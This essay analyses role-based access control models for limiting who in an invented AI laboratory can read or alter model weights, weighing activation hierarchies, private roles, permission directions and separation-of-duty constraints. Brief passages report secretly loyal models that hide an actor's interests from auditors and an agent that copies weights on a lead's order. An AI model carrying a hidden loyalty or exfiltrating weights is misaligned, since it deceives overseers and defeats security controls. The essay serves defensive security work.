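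The limit on active roles per session would matter if Director inherited only from Security Manager and an administrator assigned the directors separately to Research Lead and Infrastructure Manager. A director who could activate several roles at once could use all six checkpoint permissions in one session. If directors could activate only one role at a time, no session would combine storage administration (S) with control of the decryption key (K), but a director could still copy the encrypted checkpoint in one session and obtain the key in the next.

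### A wider hierarchy for activation

Sandhu's *Role Activation Hierarchies* (1998) proposed splitting the role hierarchy in two, nine years before he co-wrote the defence of an integrated hierarchy. One hierarchy would determine which permissions a role inherits, and the other which roles its members may activate. Despite its name, the activation hierarchy corresponds to user inheritance, not activation inheritance, because it lets members choose which roles to activate without activating any automatically.

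His example is a shop with the roles Cashier and Manager. A manager can correct errors that a cashier cannot, and can also work as a cashier, but nobody may use both roles at the same time. Managers should be able to activate Cashier without an administrator enrolling each of them in it. This suggests placing Manager above Cashier. But if Manager also inherits Cashier's permissions, a manager gets both sets at once, which the rule is meant to prevent.

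Kuhn had identified this impasse in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997). In Kuhn's model, activating a role also activates every role below it. If a role were senior to two mutually exclusive roles, activating it would activate both together, which the rule forbids, so nobody could ever use it. Kuhn concluded that mutually exclusive roles cannot have a common senior. A system with any such pair therefore cannot have a role like the laboratory's Director, which contains all the others.

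Sandhu resolved the impasse by letting the activation hierarchy extend further than the inheritance hierarchy. In the shop, Manager is senior to Cashier for activation but not for inheritance. If ⊒ stands for the activation order and ≥ for the inheritance order, the two rules are:

roles that *u* may activate = { *r* : (*u*, *r′*) ∈ UA for some role *r′* ⊒ *r* }

permissions in session *s* = { *p* : (*p*, *r″*) ∈ PA for some role *r″* and some active role *r* ≥ *r″* }

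Sandhu requires every inheritance link to be an activation link as well, but not the reverse.

He arrived at the idea by comparing roles with the security levels used for classified information. A person with Top Secret clearance can also open an Unclassified session, but under the strict version of the rules, each session may write only at its own level. The person must be able to switch to the lower level without bringing that level's write permission into the higher one.

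### A lead without W by default

The laboratory could use Sandhu's arrangement to keep W out of a lead's ordinary sessions. It would replace the inheritance link between Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer with an activation-only link, and link Research Lead directly to Researcher. Tomas would then start with permission to query the model and submit jobs (I and J), and get W only when he activated Pretraining Engineer.

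This goes slightly beyond Sandhu's stated principle, which covers roles that people may not use simultaneously. He considered ordinary inheritance sufficient for other roles. But his definitions allow this extension, and one of his diagrams has a role whose members may activate two roles that it does not inherit from, with no rule against combining them.

The infrastructure branch needs the same change. Infrastructure Manager would inherit from Infrastructure Engineer, keeping S, and have an activation-only link to Checkpoint Storage Operator. Otherwise infrastructure managers would still inherit W, and the directors would inherit it from them.

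| | Original hierarchy | Two activation-only links |
|---|---|---|
| People who have W with only their assigned role active | 23 | 12 |
| People who can obtain W by activating a role open to them | 23 | 23 |

The twelve are the eight pretraining engineers and four storage operators. The directors are no longer among them, but their role still inherits both S and K, which together are enough to decrypt a copy. To prevent that, the laboratory would also have to make the link between Director and Security Manager activation-only.

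Li and colleagues acknowledged that a second hierarchy adds flexibility but said it complicates the model. The PostgreSQL database offers a similar choice between inheriting a role's permissions and switching to the role.

### Mixing kinds of links

Joshi, Bertino and Ghafoor extended Sandhu's idea in *Hybrid Role Hierarchy for Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model* (2002) by distinguishing three kinds of links that can coexist in one hierarchy. An inheritance-only link passes permissions up but does not let senior members activate the junior role. An activation-only link does the reverse. A general link does both, as in most role hierarchies.

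The inheritance-only link would be the worst of the three for leads, because Research Lead would always have W and Tomas could not avoid that by choosing the junior role. Sandhu's model excludes such links.

Mixing types of links can hide where a permission came from. Suppose the laboratory moved W into a new role called Weight Reader and let Pretraining Engineer inherit from it. Tomas has an activation-only link to Pretraining Engineer. When he activates that role, he gets W, although Weight Reader itself never becomes active. An auditor who searched the session records only for Weight Reader would miss him. Joshi and colleagues give rules for working out such indirect relations.

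*Formal Foundations for Hybrid Hierarchies in GTRBAC* (Joshi, Bertino and Ghafoor, 2006) warns that determining which roles a user can activate together is not straightforward, even in a fairly small hybrid hierarchy, and provides a formal method for doing so. A laboratory with three activation-only links could probably do this by hand, but one with hundreds of roles would need software.

### How much a dormant role protects

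A dormant role is one that a user may activate but has left off. Keeping W dormant mainly reduces how long it is exposed. Suppose each of the eleven leads, managers and directors is logged in for 160 hours a month and needs the weight files for one of those hours. If their roles inherit W, it is available in their sessions for 1,760 person-hours a month. If they activate it only when they need it, that falls to 11 person-hours. During the other 1,749, a script running in their sessions that copies every folder it can read would not copy the checkpoint.

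The protection against a hijacked session is limited, because an attacker who can issue commands in Tomas's session could activate Pretraining Engineer just as he could. ANSI's AddActiveRole function checks that the user is authorized for the role and owns the session, but it does not require a password, a reason or anyone's approval. To stop this, the laboratory would have to make activation require something the attacker does not have, such as a physical security key.

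| Event | If Research Lead inherits W | If W is in a dormant role |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas runs a script that copies every folder it can read | It copies the checkpoint | It does not |
| An attacker controls his session, and activation needs no further proof | The attacker can read the weights | The attacker can read them after activating the role |
| An attacker controls his session, and activation needs a security key | The attacker can read the weights | The attacker has to wait for Tomas to activate the role |
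| An attacker has his password and security key | The attacker can read the weights | The attacker can read them after activating the role |
| Tomas decides to copy the weights | He can | He can after activating the role |

Even in the third case, a patient attacker may succeed. Tomas will activate the role when he needs to work on the weight files, and from then on the attacker can read them too.

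In the last two cases, a dormant role adds only a step. Joshi and colleagues make this limit explicit in one of their axioms:

*u* can activate *r*, and *p* can be acquired through *r* ⇒ *u* can acquire *p*

Anyone deciding whom to trust with the weights should therefore count 23 people, not 12. The extra step does help somewhat with detection, because the system can record it. If a lead normally activates the role twice a year, a third activation late at night is easy to notice. If Research Lead inherits W, leads don't activate a separate role, so the system has no such activation to record.

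Some systems cannot keep a role dormant. Li and colleagues describe central management products that translate roles into accounts and group memberships on other machines and have no sessions of their own. In their reply, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu cite Role Control Center, a NIST system of this kind. When a user logs in to one of the connected machines, the local session includes the groups that Role Control Center has assigned to that user. If one of Tomas's groups can read the checkpoint, he has W as soon as he logs in.

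The 2006 model by Joshi and colleagues can also limit how long a role stays active, how often a user activates it and how many people use it at once. A time limit alone would do little to protect weights. At an assumed 1 GiB per second, someone could copy all 621 GiB of the 166.7-billion-weight model in just over ten minutes, well within a two-hour limit.

A condition that depends on another person is more useful. In a hospital example from Joshi and colleagues, a trainee nurse's role becomes available ten minutes after a particular day nurse activates her own role, and it stays available for two hours. The laboratory could give leads a separate weight-reading role that becomes available only after a security analyst starts a session to supervise its use. If leads had no other route to W, neither Tomas nor someone with his full credentials could open the checkpoint until the analyst had started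 that session.

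## Whether managers need their subordinates' permissions

Dormant roles, time limits and a supervising analyst restrict how a research lead uses raw weight access (W), but they don't settle whether a lead should be able to get it. In the invented laboratory, 11 of the 23 people with W have it only because they rank above others who do. Moffett and Lupu (1999), in *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control*, argued that rank is usually a poor reason for passing on a permission. A role diagram can mix up three hierarchies: kinds of role, parts of an activity, and lines of supervision.

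### Three hierarchies in one diagram

A hierarchy of kinds runs from general roles to specific ones. A cardiologist is a kind of doctor, and in the laboratory a pretraining engineer is a kind of researcher. Inheriting permissions suits this hierarchy because Ines, a pretraining engineer, also does a researcher's work, querying the model (I) and submitting jobs (J). The hierarchy doesn't depend on rank, since a pretraining engineer need not manage any researchers. Moffett and Lupu call a general role with no members of its own, such as Employee, a virtual role.

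A hierarchy of activities divides each activity into its parts. Financial control, for example, includes accounting, which includes preparing and approving the accounts payable. Similarly, training a frontier model includes pretraining, which includes restarting failed runs from a saved checkpoint. People higher up are responsible for more activities, but they can either do each one themselves or delegate it. Tomas is responsible for restarts but delegates them to Ines, so he needs her permissions only if he also restarts runs himself. Responsibility can also cross management lines. Keeping a second copy of the checkpoint is part of pretraining, but the storage operators who verify that copy report to an infrastructure manager.

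A supervision hierarchy is the management chart. It ranks positions, which Moffett and Lupu define as named places with one occupant each. A position can carry several roles. Tomas's position makes him Ines's supervisor, makes him responsible for certain activities and may make him the reviewer of some of her work. The laboratory could give the activities or the reviewing to someone else, but the supervisor's role stays with the position. Inheriting permissions does not work in this hierarchy because managing Ines does not make Tomas a pretraining engineer.

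Six of the laboratory's 12 links connect a role to a more general one, such as Checkpoint Storage Operator to Infrastructure Engineer. The other six follow the management chart, and all eleven people who inherit W get it through at least one of them. If the laboratory deleted the six management links and linked Research Lead directly to Researcher, since a research lead is also a researcher, only the twelve pretraining engineers and storage operators would have W. Nobody would have both storage administration (S) and control of the decryption key (K).

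### What a delegator gives up

Moffett and Lupu base their objection on the principles that large organisations use to control their staff. One is separation of duties, which splits a critical transaction between two people. Another is delegation, in which managers give someone else part of their work and full authority to carry it out. The managers give up the immediate power to do that work but can revoke the delegation. They would have no reason to delegate work that they could do satisfactorily themselves, and once they have delegated it, they should ensure its quality through supervision and review instead of taking it over. They remain accountable, and usually cannot escape blame for a serious failure by saying that the job was someone else's.

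The paper turns this principle into rules for an access control system. Suppose Tomas has a set of permissions R₁ and delegates part of it, R₂, to Ines:

Ines gains: R₂

Tomas keeps: R₁ − R₂, and the right to revoke R₂ from Ines

If R₁ contains J and W, and R₂ contains only W, Tomas keeps only J after delegating R₂ to Ines. Under ANSI's inheritance, both would have W. Tomas can choose whether Ines may delegate R₂ further, and a stricter version of the scheme allows managers to delegate only to people directly below them. He cannot delegate W again while the first delegation stands, so to give it to a team of eight engineers, he would have to delegate it to their shared role or separately for each training run.

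Under these rules, Tomas could still regain W by revoking the delegation, much as he could by activating a dormant role, but he would find it harder to use W unnoticed. Revoking the delegation would take W from Ines and make her next attempt to restart a run fail, whereas activating a dormant role would not affect her. The laboratory could prevent even this by letting Tomas appoint pretraining engineers without ever holding W himself. Moffett and Lupu describe schemes in which security administrators grant authority that they may not exercise.

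Review complements delegation. In a review, one person, typically the superior, examines another's actions afterwards, usually without having had direct control over them at the time. This works reasonably well for payments, because a company can sometimes get its money back. A laboratory cannot recall a copied checkpoint, so a review the next morning would not undo the theft, though it might identify the culprit and deter others. The laboratory should therefore limit who has W, however good its reviews are.

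The evidence for these principles is Moffett and Lupu's own experience of large organisations. They report that all of these organisations had explicit control principles that auditors enforced. They did not measure whether companies that follow the principles suffer fewer losses.

### What managers would use the access for

Supervising work is the most common reason to give managers broad access. Moffett and Lupu list monitoring, appraising, advising, praising and admonishing as parts of supervision, and they consider these activities outside the scope of any access control system of their time. To judge a training run, Tomas needs evaluation results, a record of failed jobs and a dashboard that plots the model's errors during training. He can use I and J to try the model himself. If he suspects that a checkpoint is damaged, he can submit a job that reports summary statistics for each layer,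 provided the service never returns the weights.

Moffett and Lupu accept that an organisation could let managers read any document their subordinates can read, because the control principles in their paper protect the integrity of transactions, not confidentiality. Their main worry is that a manager might copy a draft before it is finished, so they would give managers read access only once the system marks a document as completed.

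This rule makes sense for a report, which managers have to read in order to use. Applied to checkpoints, it would keep managers from the early ones, which are worth relatively little, and release the finished one to all 23 people, even though a thief would want that one most. Nobody evaluates a model by reading billions of numbers, so Tomas needs the evaluation report, which he can read without W.

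Managers may also need their subordinates' permissions to cover absences. Moffett and Lupu would let permissions pass up only one level, so that an absent employee's immediate superior can act in an emergency. An independent person or someone further up would then review the superior's actions. They prefer this to leaving a password in an envelope in a desk drawer, which lets the stand-in act under the absent person's name. In the laboratory, the one-level limit would leave 21 people with W, because only the directors are more than one level above a role that holds it.

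The laboratory also needs such cover less than an office where only one clerk can do a job, because it has four storage operators. If each is away one day in ten, independently of the others, all four will be away together one day in 10,000. The real figure would be higher because holidays and illnesses tend to coincide, but a rota would fix that without giving three managers permanent access to the weights.

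Most emergencies don't require anyone to read the weights either. If a thief is copying the checkpoint, someone has to disable an account or cut a network connection. If a model is behaving dangerously, someone has to shut it down. Managers can have permission to do these things without W. A damaged checkpoint that halts an expensive training run is a harder case, because someone may have to open the file in the middle of the night. The engineers on call would already have W. If none of them answered, a manager could get temporary access with a second person's approval. This should be rare enough for someone to review every case.

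The best argument for senior access is that some leaders do technical work. Moffett and Lupu accept that inheritance along lines of supervision may suit "expert-led organisations where the boss is very proactive". An AI laboratory may fit this description better than a bank. A lead who debugs training runs may well need W, since RAND found that popular debugging software provides full access to the weights. But the lead needs it because of the work rather than the rank, and an administrator can assign that lead to the Pretraining Engineer role by name. If two of the six leads do such work and W no longer passes along management lines, 14 people have W, and someone has decided to give it to each of them.

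Moffett and Lupu also describe control principles as nearly universal in established organisations that handle valuable assets such as money. A frontier checkpoint is such an asset, even if the company that trained it is informal. Some AI companies already restrict their senior staff in other ways. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval before visiting the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

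Moffett and Lupu judged these uses of inheritance "rather unimportant" and doubted they justified the added complexity. They thought hierarchies were much more useful for controlling who may change permissions, for example by allowing managers to delegate only within their own part of the organisation.

### Senior staff as a source of risk

Upward inheritance may also be inappropriate in many organisations because senior managers lack the competence or experience for more junior work, as Crampton (2003) notes in *On Permissions, Inheritance and Role Hierarchies*. This applies more to a director who oversees research, infrastructure and security than to a research lead who was a pretraining engineer last year. Handling a file safely takes skill, even though copying it does not. A director might leave a copy on an unprotected drive, or open a checkpoint containing hidden code, which would then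 run with all six permissions.

Attackers also seek out senior people. Abnormal AI's *Meet VENOM* (2026) describes a campaign to steal login credentials that ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and selected its targets by name. Of the recipients whose job titles were known, 60% were C-level executives, presidents or chairmen. The campaign could capture accounts even when they had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. National Law Review's *Social Engineering Schemes Target C-Suite Executives* (2026) relays a warning from the security company ReliaQuest that former affiliates of the Black Basta criminal group had automated an attack that could open a live remote session on a senior leader's machine within minutes. If that leader's role inherits W, the attacker might be able to start copying the weights immediately.

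The trend dates back to at least 2019, when Fortune reported Verizon's finding that senior executives were 12 times more likely to be targets of social attacks, such as phishing emails, than in previous years. That figure doesn't compare executives with junior staff, but a 2025 survey by Yubico, which makes security keys, does. BetaNews' *Executives more likely to take phishing bait than junior staff* reports that executives in the survey were more likely to take the bait than entry-level employees, of whom 8.8% did. Executives were also more confident, with 44% thinking their company's cybersecurity was very good, against 25% of entry-level employees.

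Executives may also weaken the controls meant to protect them. Verizon's *A guide to executive cybersecurity protection* cites a survey in which 49% of C-level executives said they had asked to bypass at least one security measure in the past year. Companies may have refused many of these requests, but an executive who inherits access to the weights through a role hierarchy doesn't have to ask anyone for it.

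Most of these figures come from companies that sell security products, and none of them is specific to AI developers. They support the claim that attackers often pursue executives, but they do not show how much more likely a research director is to lose an account than a pretraining engineer, whom a well-informed spy might prefer. The number of people with access matters even if the risk is equal. Suppose that each person with W has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is then:

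12 people: 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

23 people: 1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21%

If the risk were 3% for each of the eleven senior people and 1% for the rest, the chance would rise to about 37%.

Leaders could also misuse their access deliberately. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) divides insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. Inheriting subordinates' permissions increases a leader's opportunity. The paper recommends that developers report to regulators approximately how many people can query a model, how many can fine-tune it and how many can access its weights. The laboratory's figures would be 76, 76 and 23. If the laboratory counted only people whose roles hold each permission directly, it would report 60, 60 and 12, and leave out every lead and director.

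*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group of conspirators could use a company's internal AI systems to overthrow an elected government. Company leaders would be well placed to do this because they can influence who uses the most capable models and for what. Removing their direct access to the model weights would do little to prevent it, because they could still run the model on the company's own machines. They would probably prefer to do that anyway, since a private copy is of limited use without a great deal of computing power. The main advantage of a copy is that the company could not monitor it or switch it off.

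A leader might instead want to alter the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users, and gives an AI company executive as one such actor. Researchers can already train secret loyalties into openly available models on a small scale, and audits that examine only a model's answers fail to detect them. The paper also describes a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this behaviour alone does not prove intent.

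To plant such a loyalty, a leader would have to change the weights, not read them. In the laboratory, a director could use J to fine-tune an altered version and S to replace the original with it. Only the two directors have both permissions, because the Director role inherits from both the research and infrastructure branches. Removing the management links would therefore make both theft and this kind of sabotage harder, whereas withdrawing W alone would not make the sabotage harder.

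### When a leader gives the order

Taking W away from leaders is still useful when they can order an engineer to copy the file, because the order involves a second person. This matters most when someone other than the leader is giving the order. An attacker who takes over Tomas's account can copy the checkpoint alone if Tomas has W, but otherwise has to persuade Ines to do it.

Ines might be persuaded, since attackers can impersonate people convincingly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reports that hackers posed as prominent people to approach US policy researchers, then tried to steal access to the researchers' cloud accounts. Ines should therefore confirm any request to copy weights, either in person or by calling a number she already has. A message from Tomas's real account is not enough, because an attacker may control it.

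If the order really comes from Tomas, Ines can ask why he needs a copy, refuse or report him. Suppose each of the eight pretraining engineers has a 10% chance of obeying an improper order. If he asks them one after another, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. But there is a 90% chance that the first engineer refuses, and then someone knows what he is trying to do. The protection depends mainly on whether engineers report such requests. Delaney and colleagues recommend training to recognise coercion and confidential reporting channels for employees who believe they are being targeted. Such a channel would be useless here if it led back to the engineer's own manager.

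Tomas could improve his odds by asking the engineer most loyal to him or most afraid of losing a job. If he also appoints the engineers, he could choose one for that purpose. The laboratory could require multi-party authorization, which Delaney and colleagues suggest for sensitive operations, with a second approver from outside the research branch. A security analyst could approve requests from research leads, but would be a weaker check on the directors because the other 116 staff all work under them. An approver independent of the directors would have to answer to someone else, such as the company's board.

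All of this assumes the subordinate is a person who might refuse. If a laboratory gives W to an AI agent that carries out any instruction from a research lead, the lead can copy the weights without involving anyone else, even if the lead's own role has no permission to read them.

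## Ways to keep a permission from reaching senior roles

If a laboratory does not want rank alone to grant raw access to model weights, it could delete the management links from its role hierarchy. Leads and managers would then also lose everything else they inherit through those links, such as the training dashboards that pretraining engineers use. More selectively, administrators can move the weight-access permission to a role that no other role inherits from, stop senior roles from inheriting it, set its direction of inheritance separately, or forbid certain combinations of roles.

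### Private roles

Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a software project in which a project supervisor role inherits from a test engineer role. The testers may have good reasons to keep some permissions, such as access to unfinished work, from the supervisor. An administrator can then create a second role, test engineer′, that inherits from test engineer, assign those permissions to it, and move the testers there. The supervisor still inherits from test engineer, but test engineer′ is a private role, meaning that no other role inherits from it.

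The invented laboratory can split Pretraining Engineer in the same way, into a shared role that keeps the old name and a private role, Pretraining Engineer′, that holds W. It can do the same with Checkpoint Storage Operator. The commands in ANSI's standard are enough for this. The AddAscendant command creates a role directly above an existing one. The administrator then gives W to the new role and assigns the engineers to it. The administrator should remove W and the engineers from the old role only after that, so that nobody loses access in the middle of a training run. The two splits take 30 commands, 24 of which move the twelve people.

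| Role | Assigned users | Authorized users | Authorized permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Engineer (shared) | 0 | 16 | I, J |
| Pretraining Engineer′ (private) | 8 | 8 | I, J, W |
| Research Lead | 6 | 8 | I, J |
| Checkpoint Storage Operator (shared) | 0 | 9 | S |
| Checkpoint Storage Operator′ (private) | 4 | 4 | S, W |
| Infrastructure Manager | 3 | 5 | S |
| Director | 2 | 2 | I, J, S, L, K |

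The number of people with W falls from 23 to 12, while the number of roles rises from 11 to 13 and the number of links from 12 to 14. Leads and managers cannot get W by activating the private roles either, because membership passes down only from senior roles and no role is senior to a private role. This is true under all three readings of inheritance, and it is the main advantage over a dormant role, which a lead can activate.

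Private roles also make an audit easier, because a role with no seniors has the same assigned and authorized users. The auditor can get all twelve people's names by listing the members of the two private roles.

The directors could still use storage administration (S) and control of the decryption key (K) to decrypt a copy. The laboratory can prevent this by splitting the Key Custodian role as well. Three people would then have K instead of seven, nobody would have both permissions, and there would be 14 roles.

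Administrators could undo these arrangements by mistake. Sandhu and colleagues suggest capping the shared role at zero members, so that every tester has to join the private one. In the laboratory, putting an engineer in the shared role would do little harm, since the engineer would be unable to open the checkpoint and would soon complain. Linking Research Lead to Pretraining Engineer′ would be worse, because it would give W back to eight people. Sandhu and colleagues also describe two constraints that are more useful here. The first limits how many senior roles a role may have, and the laboratory can set this limit to zero for each private role. The second limits how many roles may hold a permission, and the laboratory can set this limit to two for W, so that nobody can assign W directly to Research Lead.

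If the laboratory uses the cap on members, the cap must count only people assigned directly, because the shared Pretraining Engineer role still has 16 authorized users. Sandhu and colleagues leave open which kind of membership such limits should count.

Private roles also work in most limited hierarchies, because each private role has only one immediate descendant. They do not work in a product that allows each role only one immediate ascendant, because Pretraining Engineer has two, Research Lead and the private role.

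### Letting a permission rise part of the way

A permission may need to reach one level of management but not the next. Sandhu and colleagues describe a project with a subproject of four roles: one for all its members, two for its tasks and one for its supervisor. The subproject's supervisor should inherit its private permissions, but the supervisor of the whole project should not. Sandhu and colleagues solve this by copying all four roles, connecting the copies in the same pattern and placing each copy above its original. Members of the subproject move to the copies, called a private subhierarchy, and the project supervisor inherits only from the originals.

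Suppose all six research leads needed W to debug training runs, but the directors did not need it. An administrator would have to copy only two roles, Pretraining Engineer and Research Lead, because the researchers' role has no permissions that must be kept from the directors. Copying the full research branch would add three roles and require the administrator to move 74 people. Research Lead′ would inherit from both Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer′, and the leads would move to it. With the storage operators' role split as before, the laboratory would have 14 roles, and 18 people would hold W.

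This arrangement requires a general hierarchy, because Research Lead′ inherits directly from two roles. It also makes sense only if every lead needs W. If only two do, an administrator can assign those two to Pretraining Engineer′.

### Whether the extra roles matter

Moffett and Lupu object that private roles cancel out the reduction in administrative work that makes hierarchies attractive. They consider an organisation where people keep private files on the company's computers or want to hide drafts from their superiors, so each user would need a private role. Administrators would assign fewer permissions because of inheritance, but they would have to maintain more roles and a more complicated hierarchy.

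Because each person's drafts are different, protecting them with private roles would require one for each of the laboratory's 118 staff, bringing the total to 129 roles. That is far too many, and file permissions controlled by each owner would protect the drafts better. But all eight pretraining engineers need the same access to the same checkpoint, so one private role is enough for them.

A private role can also hold any number of permissions, so each job needs at most one, however many permissions must be kept from the roles above it. Nine of the laboratory's roles have both members and a role above them. If each needed a private counterpart, the laboratory would have 20 roles in total.

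A laboratory that had many checkpoints with different readers could need more private roles. Ten projects, each with its own engineers and storage operators, would need 20. But keeping those teams apart would require separate roles even without a hierarchy.

The complaint about complexity is more justified. A new administrator would find two roles for pretraining engineers, one of them empty, and might delete the empty one as a leftover. Clear names and a written explanation would probably prevent this when there are only two or three such pairs.

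### Blocking inheritance

Some systems leave the roles as they are and block certain permissions from passing up. In the laboratory, an administrator would mark the two assignments of W as ones that seniors do not inherit. If B is the set of blocked assignments, a role's permissions become:

authorized permissions(*r*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA, or (*p*, *r′*) ∈ PA and (*p*, *r′*) ∉ B for some role *r′* with *r* ≥ *r′* }

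As with private roles, twelve people would then have W through their own roles. The laboratory would still have 11 roles and 12 links, nobody would have to move, and the administrator would change two settings instead of entering 30 commands.

Sandhu and colleagues prefer private roles because, with a block, the hierarchy no longer shows accurately who has which permissions. Research Lead is still senior to Pretraining Engineer but lacks W, so an auditor working from the role diagram would count 23 people with W instead of 12.

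A diagram that overstates access is safer than one that understates it, but it can still cause problems. Auditors who know this have to check every permission for exceptions. The exceptions are also easy to lose. If the laboratory moved its roles, links and assignments to a product that doesn't support blocking, eleven people would regain W and the diagram would look the same. Private roles would still work after the move because they consist of ordinary roles and links.

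A block on permissions may also leave senior staff as members of the junior role. Tomas, the research lead, would still be an authorized user of Pretraining Engineer. He and the ten other leads, managers and directors could activate that role and read the checkpoint unless the product also blocked activation.

An explicit prohibition on a senior role can't replace blocking inheritance, because it also affects the junior roles. Moffett and Lupu point out that prohibitions pass down the hierarchy in the model by Sandhu and colleagues. This follows from the rule that a senior role has all its juniors' permissions, so leads can lack access to the weights only if engineers lack it too. If an administrator prohibited Research Lead from accessing the weights but left inheritance otherwise intact, the engineers would lose access they need for their work.

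### Permissions with a direction

Crampton made such exceptions part of the model by giving every permission a direction. An upward permission passes to more senior roles, as in an ordinary hierarchy, a downward permission passes to more junior ones, and a neutral permission applies only to the roles an administrator assigned it to.

Let R(*p*) be the roles to which administrators assigned permission *p* directly. The symbol ↑ adds every role senior to these, and ↓ adds every role junior to them. Crampton defines the effective roles of *p*, written RE(*p*), as follows:

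RE(*p*) = ↑R(*p*) if *p* is upward

RE(*p*) = ↓R(*p*) if *p* is downward

RE(*p*) = R(*p*) if *p* is neutral

A user can exercise *p* in a session *s* if at least one active role is among its effective roles:

active roles(*s*) ∩ RE(*p*) ≠ ∅

For W, R(*p*) consists of Pretraining Engineer and Checkpoint Storage Operator. The direction makes a large difference to who can read the checkpoint:

| Direction of W | Effective roles | People with W when only their assigned role is active | People who can get W by activating a role open to them |
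|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Pretraining Engineer, Research Lead, Checkpoint Storage Operator, Infrastructure Manager, Director | 23 | 23 |
| Downward | Pretraining Engineer, Researcher, Checkpoint Storage Operator, Infrastructure Engineer, Employee | 92 | 118 |
| Neutral | Pretraining Engineer, Checkpoint Storage Operator | 12 | 23 |

Downward permissions would be dangerous for controlling access to weights, but they are useful in systems for classified information, where people may write to files above their level without being able to read them. Crampton mentions an audit file to which junior roles add entries. Senior roles can read the file but must not be able to change it.

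Crampton makes every read-only permission upward to reproduce the rules for classified information. This suits documents, since someone with a high clearance should be able to open anything at a lower level, but it is the wrong setting for a checkpoint. He also notes that a system could determine a permission's direction from the type of operation. A product that did so would probably make W upward, along with every other read permission. Chen's (2011) thesis, *Analyzing and Developing Role-Based Access Control Models*, develops the model further and lets administrators make chosen read permissions neutral.

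Under one of Crampton's rules, if a permission allows everything that another permission on the same object allows, and more, it must be neutral or have the same direction as the weaker one. Once W is neutral, a permission to both read and overwrite the checkpoint must therefore be neutral too, so leads cannot inherit the ability to read the file through that broader permission.

However, the rule compares only permissions on the same object. S applies to the encrypted files and K applies to the key, so the directors can still inherit both. The laboratory would have to make K neutral as well.

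### A floor under senior users

Crampton acknowledges that neutral permissions do not keep senior users out, because those users can still activate junior roles. He suggests adding a floor for each user, a set of roles that the user may not activate, along with everything below them. If R(*u*) is the set of roles assigned to user *u*, and F(*u*) is that user's floor, then:

roles that *u* may activate = ↓R(*u*) \ ↓F(*u*)

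The backslash means "except". With a floor at Pretraining Engineer, Tomas could activate only Research Lead. He could still query the model and submit jobs, because those permissions are upward. But he could no longer open a session as a Researcher to limit what a malicious script could do, since Researcher is below the floor.

A director would need a floor with two roles, Pretraining Engineer and Checkpoint Storage Operator. This would leave 6 of the 11 roles open, none of which carries W. If K were also neutral, the floor would have to include Key Custodian, leaving only 4 roles open.

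The laboratory would have to maintain floors for 11 people. If an administrator promoted an engineer to Research Lead and forgot to add a floor, the new lead could still activate Pretraining Engineer and read the checkpoint. With private roles, the engineer would lose W as soon as the administrator replaced the old role with the new one. Crampton left floors for further research.

### Separation-of-duty constraints

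A separation-of-duty constraint limits which roles one person may combine, whereas the other methods change how roles inherit permissions. A static constraint applies to all the roles a user is authorized for, while a dynamic one applies only to the roles active in a session.

In ANSI's standard, a static constraint consists of a set of roles, *rs*, and a number, *n*. No user may be authorized for *n* or more roles in the set. If SSD is the collection of all such constraints, the rule is:

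for every (*rs*, *n*) ∈ SSD and every *t* ⊆ *rs* with |*t*| ≥ *n*:

⋂ authorized users(*r*), over every role *r* in *t*, = ∅

Suppose the laboratory wants nobody to be both a Checkpoint Storage Operator and a Key Custodian. The constraint's set contains those two roles, and *n* is 2. Nine people are authorized for the first role and seven for the second. The two directors are authorized for both because their role is senior to both, so they violate the constraint. ANSI's command for creating the constraint therefore fails until the laboratory removes the directors from one of the groups, for example by deleting the link between Director and Security Manager.

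Without hierarchies, the standard uses a simpler formula that counts only assigned users. The count would be four operators and three custodians, with no overlap, so the constraint would be satisfied. A product that supports both hierarchies and static constraints must use the formula that counts authorized users.

### What the constraint does to the laboratory

If the laboratory deletes the link to Security Manager, 23 people still have W, because the directors inherit it from the research and infrastructure branches. A constraint between the lead and Pretraining Engineer roles wouldn't work either. It would fail immediately because every lead is already authorized for Pretraining Engineer, and ANSI rules out such constraints between roles in the same chain.

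A constraint can prevent one person from holding both S and K, but only if it names the right roles. The constraint between Checkpoint Storage Operator and Key Custodian names the wrong role for S, because the laboratory assigned S to Infrastructure Engineer. An administrator could still add one of the 20 infrastructure engineers to Key Custodian, which would give that person both permissions. The laboratory should replace Checkpoint Storage Operator with Infrastructure Engineer in the constraint, because the 29 authorized users of Infrastructure Engineer include the storage operators and everyone else who inherits S.

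Kuhn identified the general problem. Two roles may be mutually exclusive while the permissions of one of them are also available through other roles. He therefore stated a safety condition in terms of permissions. If C(*t*) is the set of permissions needed for a sensitive task *t*, and P(*r*) is the set of permissions that role *r* has, then for every user *u*:

C(*t*) ⊄ ⋃ P(*r*), over every role *r* for which *u* is authorized

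C(*t*) contains S and K when *t* is decrypting the checkpoint, so no user's roles may provide both. Kuhn suggests simplifying the analysis by giving each sensitive permission to a single role, from which others can inherit it. The laboratory already does this with S and K.

The effect also depends on the number *n*. The laboratory could put Pretraining Engineer, Infrastructure Engineer and Key Custodian in one set. If *n* is 2, nobody may combine any two of the three branches. If *n* is 3, only combining all three is forbidden, so the directors could give up the research branch and still keep both S and K.

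### How a violation can pass the check

The static check works only if members of a senior role also count as members of the junior roles it inherits from. Li and colleagues describe how the check can miss a senior role when only permissions are inherited. The Director role would then have both S and K, but the directors would not be authorized users of Infrastructure Engineer or Key Custodian. The check would compare the 20 infrastructure engineers with the three key custodians, find nobody in both groups and pass.

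Dynamic constraints have a similar weakness. If activating Director does not also activate the roles below it, the session has only one active role, and a rule against combining two of those lower roles does not apply. Li and colleagues inferred that the functions in ANSI's standard permit this.

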